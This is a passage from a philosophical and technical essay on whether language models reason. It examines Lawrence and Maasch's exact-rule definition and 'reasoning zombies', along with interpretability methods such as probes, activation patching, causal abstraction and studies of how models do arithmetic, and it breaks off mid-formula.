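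The mathematician fits this view because she had forgotten the proof, so it was new to her in the way that matters. If she had recited it from memory, she would not have been reasoning. The two networks also fit, since they have stored the same things. But novelty now depends on what a system has stored and uses, rather than on what its training data contained. That makes novelty a condition on how the system reaches its answer, which is what the algorithmic criterion already concerns.

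The remaining disagreement is whether carrying out a procedure learned from others can count as reasoning. Chollet's argument doesn't settle this. In his formal scheme, a trained network is a "skill program", and the intelligence belongs to the system that trained it. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so a network's need for a huge number of examples counts against the training system, not against the procedure the network learned. Some also doubt the definition as an account of intelligence. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), for example, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but not as the whole of it.

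If applying a learned procedure doesn't count as reasoning, very little of what we call human reasoning counts either. A pupil doing long division uses a method her teacher showed her. On Broome's account, she is reasoning because she follows the rule, regardless of where she learned it.

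## Must the system follow exact rules?

A pupil who follows the rules of long division will sometimes forget to carry. Broome would say that she still reasoned, because his account allows a person to misapply a rule. In *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, the computer scientists Lawrence and Maasch (2025) set a stricter standard for machines, requiring a system to apply its rules exactly every time. Their version of the algorithmic criterion is unusually explicit, written both in mathematical notation and as a short algorithm.

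On their definition, a reasoner has a state with three parts at each step. Evidence is information that comes from outside. Beliefs are mostly conclusions from earlier steps, though a system can also start with some. Rules turn beliefs and evidence into new beliefs. If B, E and 𝓡 stand for the beliefs, evidence and rules, then the state at step t is

S_t = ⟨B_t, E_t, 𝓡_t⟩

and the next beliefs are

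B_{t+1} = r(B_t, E_{t+1}), for some rule r in 𝓡_t

"Meta rules" change the rules themselves, so a system can revise its methods as it goes.

Lawrence and Maasch count formulas, policies and decision boundaries as rules, along with the laws of logic. They say a system can learn its rules from data, so requiring rules need not mean a return to early AI, when programmers wrote the rules by hand and the resulting systems adapted badly to new situations.

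They require only the application of a rule to be exact. A separate "selector" chooses which rule to apply, and may even choose at random. They say that the choice may involve intelligence or creativity but doesn't affect whether the process is reasoning.

### A two-step deduction

Let P be "it rained", Q "the streets are wet" and R "the streets are slippery". The system has to derive R from P, "if P then Q" and "if Q then R". Lawrence and Maasch treat the premises of a deduction as evidence that arrives at the start and never changes. The only rule of inference needed is modus ponens, which we can split into two rules so that the selector has something to choose between:

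- *Rule 1*: given P and "if P then Q", add Q to the beliefs.
- *Rule 2*: given Q and "if Q then R", add R to the beliefs.

If the state doesn't contain what a rule needs, the rule leaves the beliefs as they are.

| Step | Rule applied | Evidence | Beliefs | Rules available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | P; if P then Q; if Q then R | none | 1 and 2 |
| 1 | Rule 1 | same | Q | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Rule 2 | same | Q, R | 1 and 2 |

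R is now among the beliefs, so the process stops.

A worse selector might pick Rule 2 first. That step changes nothing, because Q hasn't been derived yet. A selector that picks either rule with equal probability takes four steps on average to reach R, and one that always picks Rule 2 never reaches it. Lawrence and Maasch count all three cases as valid reasoning, because the system applies each chosen rule exactly.

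They call a step valid if and only if it results from applying one of the system's current rules to the contents of its state. A valid step is also sound if the beliefs, evidence and rules are all true by some external standard. If it didn't rain, the derivation above is still valid but not sound.

Logicians use "valid" more strictly than Lawrence and Maasch do, for arguments whose premises can't be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose a system has the rule "given Q and 'if P then Q', add P". This is a well-known fallacy. Even if rain always makes the streets wet, wet streets don't prove that it rained, because a pipe may have burst. A system that applies the rule exactly still takes a valid step in Lawrence and Maasch's sense, though an unsound one.

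Exact rules can have uncertain conclusions. One of their examples is Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose that it rains on 30% of nights, and that the streets are wet in the morning after 90% of rainy nights and 20% of dry ones. Given wet streets, the probability that it rained is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

A system that calculates this has applied a rule exactly, but one that guesses "about two-thirds" without calculating has not, even though its answer is nearly the same.

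### A rule that works 99 times in 100

Suppose the machine applies modus ponens correctly 99 times in 100, and otherwise adds the opposite of the right conclusion. The probability that both steps of the deduction are correct is 0.99², or about 98%. If the first step goes wrong, the machine adds "not Q" instead of Q. Rule 2 can't be applied without Q, so the second step doesn't produce R.

The faulty step is invalid, because neither rule produces "not Q" from this state. The 98% of runs in which nothing went wrong are harder to classify. Lawrence and Maasch define validity for single steps, and each step in these runs came from applying a rule. But they also say that validity requires a system always to execute its rules exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". On that reading, none of the machine's runs is valid, even those that go through the right steps and end at R.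 They probably intend this stricter reading, since their checklist for researchers includes whether a system's new beliefs provably result from exact rule application.

One reason to be strict is that small error rates add up over many steps, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi.

But the same machine can also be described as having two more rules, one that adds "not Q" where Rule 1 would add Q and one that adds "not R" where Rule 2 would add R. The selector picks the bad version of a rule one time in 100. Under this description, the machine applies every rule exactly, and its errors come from the selector, which may choose at random. So every run is valid, although the runs that use a bad rule are unsound.

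Whether the machine reasons depends on whether its errors occur in choosing a rule or in applying one. We can't tell which from its behavior, because both descriptions predict the same outputs with the same frequencies. We would have to look inside the machine for a selector separate from the rules, and some systems may not have one.

### Reasoning zombies

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves like a conscious person but has no conscious experience. By analogy, Lawrence and Maasch use "reasoning zombie" for a system that behaves on the surface like a reasoner but lacks the internal mechanisms needed for validity. A perfect reasoning zombie would behave like a true reasoner in all circumstances. Lawrence and Maasch consider perfect zombies purely theoretical but think imperfect ones already exist.

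They point out that a system can get right answers by memorizing, by guessing, or through "Clever Hans" effects, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. A model's chain of thought may also look like reasoning without having produced the answer. They cite several of the studies in which models failed on altered or larger problems, including Apple's puzzles, but do not try to settle whether today's reasoning models are reasoners or zombies.

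Lawrence and Maasch think testers can often tell an imperfect zombie from a reasoner, because the two must behave differently in some cases. They recommend controlling for what a system had already learned, and they expect imperfect zombies to have trouble with rare events, deliberate attacks and conditions unlike those in training.

A system can reason validly and still make mistakes if it starts from a false premise or uses a bad rule. An error therefore reveals an invalid step only if we know which rule the system was supposed to be applying. Apple researchers came close to meeting this condition when they wrote the Tower of Hanoi procedure into the prompt, and the models still failed. If the models adopted that procedure as their rule, they didn't apply it exactly, but they may have been following a different rule.

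For many purposes, a zombie may be good enough. When critics object that performance matters more than guarantees, Lawrence and Maasch answer "Sometimes yes, sometimes no". They want guarantees in fields such as medicine and policing, where a failure on a rare case could do serious harm. They presented a version of the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process* doesn't mention zombies in its title or abstract, but the accompanying poster still requires that rules be applied exactly.

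### People who slip

If reasoning requires applying rules exactly every time, people don't seem to reason, since almost everyone sometimes makes a mistake in a long sum. The brain may not work by applying rules at all. Noelle (2012) writes in *On the neural basis of rule-guided behavior* that the processes behind human behavior "bear little resemblance to the iterated application of simple symbolic rules". He adds that explicit rules sometimes appear to guide behavior, as when someone promptly follows a spoken instruction.

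Lawrence and Maasch say they make no claims about natural intelligence, which avoids the contradiction. But they also see no reason to reinvent reasoning for the sake of generative AI, and a definition that excluded people would reinvent it. Their glossary defines a "reasoning task" as one that would require an average person to reason if they hadn't seen it before, which assumes that average people do reason, even though they make mistakes.

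They could reply that a person's slips are failures of performance, not competence. We already make a similar distinction for computers. Lean, the proof-checking program that Lawrence and Maasch treat as a gold standard, runs on chips that very occasionally flip a bit by accident. No one concludes that Lean fails to apply the rules of logic, because we describe the program separately from the chip's faults. But if we can set aside a chip's faults, we need a reason not to set aside those of a pupil or a neural network.

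Lean's developers wrote down its rules, so we know what counts as a fault. Nobody wrote down a trained network's rules, so we have to know what procedure it was carrying out before we can identify a fault. This difference affects what evidence we need, but it doesn't show that a system must be free of faults to reason.

### Machines that always answer "4"

The definition is also easy to meet in some ways. Lawrence and Maasch acknowledge that a machine that answers "4" to every question passes, because it applies its one rule exactly. Another of their examples is a predictor that picks the word that most often followed the last word in its training text. If "streets" occurs 50 times in that text and "are" follows it 20 times, more often than any other word does, the predictor writes "are" after "streets". They count its output as valid reasoning about probabilities even when the sentence is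 false.

Block's imaginary machine also passes, because it looks up its stored conversations exactly and is allowed to choose among them at random. It therefore counts as a reasoner, even though Block invented it to show that good behavior isn't enough for intelligence.

Lawrence and Maasch reply that meeting their definition "is not necessarily meaningful in itself". Useful reasoning also has to suit its purpose, which may include being sound, and their checklist asks for a useful, nontrivial process. This is a reasonable way to define a broad technical term, but it is hard to reconcile with their advice that researchers and marketers should stop using "reasoning" for anything that falls short of validity. Under that advice, a company could advertise the "4" machine as a reasoner, but not a system that applies modus ponens correctly 99 times in 100.

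We could exclude the "4" machine by adding a requirement about how a system chooses its steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines reasoning as a form of search that adapts to the difficulty of the problem. It traces the idea to John Locke, who thought that when the mind can't compare two ideas directly, it searches for other ideas that connect them. In the rain example, Q connects P with R. The "4" machine doesn't search for anything, and it does the same amount of work on every question.

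Lawrence and Maasch deny that reasoning requires search. They quote Herbert Simon's description of a program that works forward from axioms until it reaches a theorem. Simon says we can see the program as searching or as reasoning, but that search is mainly about discovery, while reasoning is mainly about proof. They seem right that search isn't necessary, since someone who checks a finished proof line by line is reasoning without having to search for the steps.

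### Which rules is the network applying?

A neural network with fixed parameters that always picks the most likely token computes a function from the text so far to the next token. If we treat that whole function as the network's only rule, the network follows its rule exactly at every step, even in the runs where DeepSeek-R1 picked tokens this way and failed the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Picking tokens at random doesn't change this, because Lawrence and Maasch allow rules that involve chance.

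So whether a language model counts as a valid reasoner or a zombie depends on which descriptions of its rules we allow. It is a valid reasoner if its rule is "compute this function", but it may be a zombie if its rule is "never put a larger disk on a smaller one".

Lawrence and Maasch require researchers to say what a system's beliefs, evidence and rules are, and to justify that choice. They also say the rules should explain how the system reached its conclusion. "It computed this function of a trillion parameters" would hardly explain why a model answered "Austin". But Lawrence and Maasch say missing or unobservable rules make a system hard to explain, without claiming that its steps are therefore invalid. They would have to make explanation part of the definition to exclude the whole-network rule.

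A 2026 workshop poster leaves open whether a network's parameters can store rules, how researchers could find them, and what would ensure that the network applied them exactly. It also mentions a way around the problem, in which the network writes a program and an ordinary computer runs it. The rules can then be read in the program, and the computer applies them. A model that writes a Tower of Hanoi program and runs it would be part of a system that meets the exactness requirement, even if the model couldn't list the moves itself.

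It would help to state the rule in the problem's terms, such as pegs and disks, before looking at the results, because that would exclude the rule "do whatever this network does." We would then have to find out whether the network's internal states correspond to pegs and disks and change as the rule requires.

### Reliable instead of exact

Other algorithmic criteria are less strict. As Højer notes, a 2023 survey by Huang and Chang separates formal reasoning, which follows a set of rules, from informal reasoning, which relies on intuition, experience and common sense. Exactness is a natural requirement for formal reasoning, but most everyday reasoning is informal.

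*Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) starts from the question of whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine. People and recent language models can answer it without having studied what Greek philosophers owned, presumably by chaining rules they learned separately, perhaps one about when Aristotle lived and one about when coffee machines were invented. The paper argues that people do this "reliably enough" that there is a real phenomenon to explain. In the system it proposes, a chain of rules is sound as long as the rules hold in the kinds of situation the system encounters, including those it imagines while reasoning. Unlike the laws of logic, the rules don't have to hold in every possible situation.

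*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) uses an even looser definition. It defines reasoning as arriving at new knowledge, a plan or an action by applying inference rules or other transformations, which may be learned, to internal representations. Every layer of a language model applies a learned transformation to its hidden states, so nearly any network would qualify unless "new knowledge" is defined strictly.

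A criterion between these would require a system to follow a stated rule with a low error rate. Nobody can say exactly how low, but many useful words have vague limits. Engineers can also lower the rate by having the machine that slips one time in 100 make each step three times and take a majority vote. It would then get the step wrong only about 0.03% of the time, assuming that its slips are independent. The machine still wouldn't follow the rule exactly, but it would be odd to say that it begins to reason only when its remaining errors disappear.

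### Rule-like behavior without rules

In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Markos Valaris rejects the assumption that reasoning is essentially rule-following. He argues that reasoning must reflect the reasoner's take on her evidence, which he thinks the rule-following model can't easily accommodate. A selector that chooses at random has no such take.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* makes a different argument, that a system can behave as if it followed rules without containing any. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". We should expect this if the mind combines symbols according to rules, and they argued that the neural networks of the time couldn't explain it. But language models now show much the same ability. Even with GPT-2, an early model,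 about 67% of the sentences it produced had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data, and models generally follow the rules of grammar in new text.

The paper suggests that rules belong mainly at Marr's computational level. Logic describes the problem that a person or network is solving, while the processes inside approximate the solution and may not contain any rules. People's mistakes are consistent with this view. For example, both people and language models are worse at judging whether an argument is logically valid when their knowledge of the world interferes.

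The authors leave open whether networks contain rules. A network might implement a traditional system of symbols or work in a completely different way, and they think the truth is probably somewhere in between. But if they are right about people, then people don't usually reason by applying inner rules exactly. Exactness would therefore be a poor definition of reasoning, though it would still be a good standard for a proof checker.

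If we don't require a system to follow rules exactly, we need another way to tell whether it is following a rule imperfectly or following a different rule. Two machines could each get 99% of modus ponens problems right for different reasons. The first makes random errors, so it is following modus ponens unreliably. The second never draws a conclusion that sounds implausible, which affects one problem in 100, so it is reliably following a different rule. Under Lawrence and Maasch's definition, the second has the better claim to be a valid reasoner.

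The two machines have the same score, but repeating the problems would distinguish them. The first would usually solve a failed problem on the next try, so a majority vote over repeated attempts would remove most of its errors. The second would fail on the same problems every time.

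## How can one tell which algorithm a network carries out?

Repeating a problem can show that two machines fail in different ways, but not what steps either one takes. Researchers try to identify a language model's steps by matching the network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. Philosophers had trouble saying what such a match consists of long before language models existed.

### The rock that runs every program

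An early proposal was that a physical system runs a program if we can pair its states with the program's states so that they occur in the right order. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy, as Geiger, Harding and Icard recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025).

If we can label physical states however we like, almost any physical system runs any program. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock in the sun gets warmer every hour from nine to noon. If we label the rock's temperatures at nine and eleven "A" and those at ten and noon "B", the rock has run the program. With other labels, the same rock applies modus ponens, going from "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet" to "the streets are wet". So unless we restrict the labels, we learn nothing about a network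 by saying that it applies modus ponens.

David Chalmers replied that the pairing must also hold for states the system could have been in. A cash register that shows 7 when someone enters 3 and 4 would have shown 12 if they had entered 5 and 7. Our labels for the rock don't specify what would have happened if a cloud had covered the sun at ten. Chalmers also required the system to have separate parts that match the parts of the program's state and affect one another as the program specifies, but the rock has only its temperature.

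Researchers can check Chalmers's condition in a network by experiment, because they can set any hidden state by hand and run the rest of the computation. It is very hard to test a brain in states it never entered.

### Finding information and finding what matters

The least invasive method is to train a probe, a small, separate classifier that predicts some feature from the network's hidden states and leaves the network unchanged. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a probe for truth. Its training data are the hidden states that a model produces for labeled sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" (true) and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" (false), but not the sentences themselves. If the probe then labels new sentences correctly, the hidden states must contain information about truth, or about something that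 usually accompanies truth. One such probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not", so it had detected something narrower than truth.

A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. The hidden states for a question about Dallas must contain information about the word "Dallas". A powerful probe could itself learn which cities are in Texas and answer "Texas", even if the network never works out which state Dallas is in.

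Ablation tests whether a component matters by removing it, or overwriting its state with something uninformative, and checking whether the output changes. A large change shows that the output depended on the component, but not what the component does. Cutting a cash register's power cord stops it from adding, even though the cord doesn't do the addition. If the output doesn't change, the component may still matter, because other parts of the network can sometimes make up for its loss.

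In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy a component's activation from one run into the other. If copying an activation from a question about Fresno changes the answer to a question about Dallas from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the activation carries something that the answer depends on. This could be the city, the U.S. state or the finished answer. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) lists several related methods, including causal scrubbing, which replaces activations in ways that should leave the network's behavior unchanged if the researchers' hypothesis is right.

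These methods can identify the parts of a network involved in some behavior. To explain how those parts produce the behavior together, researchers also need a hypothesis about the whole computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that describing what each part represents is not enough.

### Testing a whole hypothesis

Activation patching can serve as an interchange intervention, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, because both copy a state from one run into another. In an interchange intervention, researchers then compare the result with what a particular algorithm predicts.

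Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Given 1, 2 and 3, this algorithm sets S to 3 and outputs 6. Given 4, 5 and 6, it sets S to 9 and outputs 15. If we replace S in the first run with S from the second, the algorithm adds 9 to the first run's c, which is 3, and outputs 12. To test the hypothesis, we find the hidden state that supposedly holds S, make the same swap in the network and check whether it also outputs 12.

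The number 12 is not the sum of either input, so the network is unlikely to produce it by accident. However, the network would also output 12 if the state held b + c, because the swap would replace 5 with 11 and the network would then add 1. Changing the second input to 4, 5 and 7 distinguishes between the two hypotheses.

| What the copied state holds | Output after copying from 4, 5, 6 | Output after copying from 4, 5, 7 |
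|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the network's output matches the prediction after 930 of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 93%.

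Causal abstraction is the relation that these experiments test for. Let L be the network and H the algorithm, and let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's. For each intervention i on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, H abstracts L if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention in the chosen set. In words, we can change the network, run it and translate the result, or we can make the matching change to the algorithm and run that, and we get the same answer either way. An IIA of 100% over all the relevant swaps means that the algorithm abstracts the network exactly. A lower figure means that it does so approximately. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that the equation alone doesn't say where the network represents each variable. A stricter version assigns every variable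 in the algorithm its own part of the network.

Networks rarely dedicate a neuron to a single variable. Suppose a network adds three numbers, where S is the sum of the first two and c is the third. One neuron holds S + 2c, another holds S − 2c, and later layers compute S + c from the two. For 1, 2 and 3 the neurons hold 9 and −3, and for 4, 5 and 6 they hold 21 and −3. If we copy only the first neuron's value from the second run into the first, both S and c change, and the network outputs 15. To change only S, we have to raise the average of the two neurons from 3 to 9 and keep their difference the same. They then hold 15 and 3, and the network outputs 12.

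Finding the right combination by hand would be impractical in a large network. A method called distributed alignment search starts from an algorithm and trains a map from hidden states to the algorithm's variables until the swaps have the predicted effects. The map is usually a rotation, which changes the axes of the space of hidden states without distorting the space.

Geiger and colleagues describe a successful case using a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, matches the relation within the second. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers trained a small neural network on the task and couldn't match these steps to particular sets of neurons, but rotating one layer's activations was enough to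 reveal them.

### Any algorithm in any network

Rotations are a limited kind of map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use any one-to-one map of the hidden states, then under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that performs the task. The conditions are that different inputs produce different hidden states, every layer can lead to every possible output, and the network is big enough for the algorithm to fit.

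The reason is much the same as with the rock. If every input produces different hidden states, a complicated enough map can identify the input from those states and then set them to whatever makes the network produce the output the algorithm would give. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Chalmers's condition doesn't prevent this, because the network still matches the algorithm when its states are altered.

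Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm identifies which of the two names the second sentence repeats, then outputs the other. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and a flexible neural network as the map. IIA was perfect at every size, even for untrained models with random parameters, although only the two largest models learned the task during training.

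The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, which these untrained models can't, so the experiment is in one way more worrying than the proof. It is also partly reassuring. IIA was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training the map, because the map had partly memorized the names. On the task with two pairs of objects, even the flexible map reached only about 50% for one implausible algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that a larger map would have succeeded.

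They compare the problem to an older dispute, never resolved, about how complex a probe should be. A simple probe may miss information that the network encodes in a complicated way, while a complex one may learn the task itself.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even when researchers restrict the maps, more than one explanation can pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used a network small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It can also check whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

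They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers when run alone, and found 85 perfect ones. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found about 536 consistent readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network where each reached an IIA of 100%. Both did, in 159 ways altogether.

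Some of this variety is harmless. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of a network, but a network could run it in both. A circuit that works when run alone also may not be one the whole network relies on. The perfect scores of two different algorithms are harder to dismiss, because interchange interventions are supposed to tell such algorithms apart.

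When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. A larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that none of these networks resembles a language model, but they say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

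They also ask whether we need a single explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Some questions about reasoning may not require choosing between explanations either. If every surviving explanation of a network includes an intermediate result, we can say that the network computes in steps without knowing which steps. But we still couldn't say whether it applies a particular rule.

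### Restricting the maps

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the space of hidden states but not bend it. This restriction has some justification beyond convenience, since later layers can probably also easily read any variable that a linear map can read. In the experiments with Pythia, linear maps also followed the models' ability much more closely during training. However, a network might store a variable in a way that no linear map can find. Researchers have seen this in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, though Geiger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in a large language model.

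Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. They studied two-digit addition in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where one internal state plausibly records whether to carry. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the carry state from the second run into the first should make the model output 81. No rotation produced this effect reliably, but a linear map with slightly more freedom did, including on sums held back for testing.

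They then examined the two dimensions that the map had picked out. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one. Moving along a second, perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. The map turned differences along the first direction into shifts along the second, but there was no evidence that the model links the two in normal use. When the researchers ablated both dimensions, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the model apparently didn't need this supposed carry state to add. A map of the same kind could also use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no one would expect of a real carry.

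The same technique works for rules that a model plainly doesn't follow. With another model, the researchers found a map for a grammar rule on which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine ones take plural verbs, as in "the woman next to the counter are". So a successful interchange intervention can show that a state can control an answer even when the model doesn't normally use it that way. In the addition experiment, ablation revealed a mistake that interchange interventions had not.

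Interventions can also put a network into states it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural hidden states with altered ones for three popular methods, including distributed alignment search, and found that all three produced unnatural states. Even simple methods that accurately controlled the output produced them. A network's behavior in such states may be poor evidence of how it usually works.

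Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always settle which algorithm a network carries out. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation even for XOR. They also doubt that one extra node is reason enough to reject a completely different account of a network.

### Testing the explanation on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues partly accept the theorem about unrestricted maps. They grant that a network implements an algorithm under any map that gives us the right control over the network, however contrived the map is. But they argue that some of these claims explain little, even when true. We usually want an explanation so that we can predict what a system will do next after seeing only a little of its behavior, and a contrived map doesn't help with that.

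For the three-number network, we could fit the map using sums of numbers below 50 and then test it on larger numbers, or on numbers written as words. If the network computes a + b in one place, the new inputs should produce the same kind of state there, and swaps should still work. A map that memorized the old sums would fail, as the map for Juana and Kristi did with new names. Geiger and colleagues also cite experiments in which finding an algorithm's variables inside a model helped predict how well the model would do on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira after researchers had studied the task with dollars.

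This is the most convincing of the proposed constraints, but it isn't sufficient. The map for the carry passed the test on sums that weren't used to fit it, presumably because both of the directions it joined were real features of the model. We would also want evidence that the network uses the connection between those directions when nobody intervenes.

Generalization can also help distinguish a rule followed imperfectly from a different rule followed exactly. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that matches the algorithm for comparing pairs except on one input. Strictly speaking, the network implements a variant of the algorithm that includes the exception. They suggest that the plain algorithm could still be the better explanation if it is simpler and therefore predicts more, or if the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. Broome's account of rule-following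 relies on a similar disposition to correct oneself.

### Does behavior have to come first?

Friedman and Duede think that internal methods are too fragile to settle psychological questions by themselves. They write about belief, desire and intention, not reasoning, but their argument would also apply to much of what people mean by "reasoning".

Friedman and Duede object to the common practice of listing the features of a mental state, such as belief, and then looking for an internal state that has them. Other mental states may share those features. For example, a lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says and fits with her other claims, much as a belief would. We can tell the two apart by watching her in other settings, because a belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across them, while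 acceptance changes with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe could draw such a distinction.

Evidence that a model plans can also be interpreted in different ways. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find an internal state that represents the word it plans to end on, but another possible ending may still influence the line. One philosopher took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its plan in the way an intention requires. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B in mind and act in ways that keep it available.

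Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields, and researchers had studied how they respond to signals that cover the whole body. Nobody realized that prey produce much narrower signals until researchers watched the fish hunt. Experiments with narrow signals then uncovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed. Friedman and Duede likewise want researchers to begin with a model's behavior over many kinds of conversation, with different prompts, tools and histories. They also want severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. They don't reject internal methods, but they deny that these supply most of the answer.

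The best answer to Friedman and Duede is in the work of Geiger and colleagues, though they didn't write it as a reply. Geiger and colleagues agree that an internal finding must help predict behavior in new circumstances. Their interchange interventions are also tied to behavior, since researchers score them by the network's outputs. The experiments that Friedman and Duede criticize at most length use probes, which aren't scored this way. Behavior alone also can't always show which algorithm a network uses. A network that computes (a + b) + c gives the same answer to every question as one that computes a + (b + c), but swapping an internal state can tell them apart.

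It still makes sense to require severe tests of internal methods. An untrained network passed the test with Juana and Kristi, so that test was not severe, regardless of the IIA. A severe version would fix the algorithm and the type of map in advance, include untrained networks for comparison, and use new names.

How much behavioral evidence we need to test a hypothesis may depend on the hypothesis. The hypothesis that a state holds a + b predicts a definite number after every swap, while the hypothesis that the state is a belief predicts much less, because beliefs affect behavior only together with goals and other beliefs. The hypothesis that a model carries out a two-step procedure is more like the one about a + b. But if reasoning also requires the model to take its premises to support its conclusion, as Boghossian holds, researchers would face the same difficulty as with the lawyer.

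## Does a collection of heuristics count as an algorithm?

Addition is a good place to look for a definite procedure inside a language model, because the right answers are undisputed and several procedures produce them. Researchers who have looked disagree about whether they found an algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each respond to some pattern in the problem and make certain answers more likely. On their account, models neither memorize sums nor follow a general method.

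### A vote on 226 − 68

The four models Nikankin and colleagues studied were two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and the older GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The models had to answer immediately, so they computed each answer in one forward pass. The figures below are for Llama3-8B, and the team reports similar results for the others. Llama3-8B receives any number up to 1,000 as a single token rather than as separate digits.

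They patched parts of the network and found a circuit that accounts for 96% of the model's performance on simple addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems. A few attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the last position. The MLPs in the later layers, which are blocks of neurons that work on one position at a time, then produce the answer. This takes only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of them.

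Each of these neurons responds to a pattern. In the problem 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to a number's remainder, to some of its digits, or to the two numbers being equal. Some respond to only one of the numbers, for example when the first is even, and pass this information to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such heuristic. They counted a match if the heuristic applied to at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most.

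No rule of this kind is enough to give 158, but a few together can be. Suppose that, besides the neuron for 150 to 180, one neuron favors results from 130 to 160 and another favors results ending in 8. (These two are made up, but they are of types that the team found.)

| Possible answer | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Ends in 8 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 157 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
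| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | no | yes | 2 |

If we remove any one of these neurons, 158 ties with another answer. The real model has many more neurons, so removing one should do less damage. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem did much more damage than removing the same number of unrelated neurons.

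The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of rules does not explain its mistakes. However, the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong. Some neurons failed to fire when they should have, and others fired but gave the right answer little support.

### Adding on a dial

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B too, along with Llama3.1-8B, and described what they found as an algorithm. They worked with sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The hidden state for a number a, they found, is close to a weighted combination of a itself and the pairs

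cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

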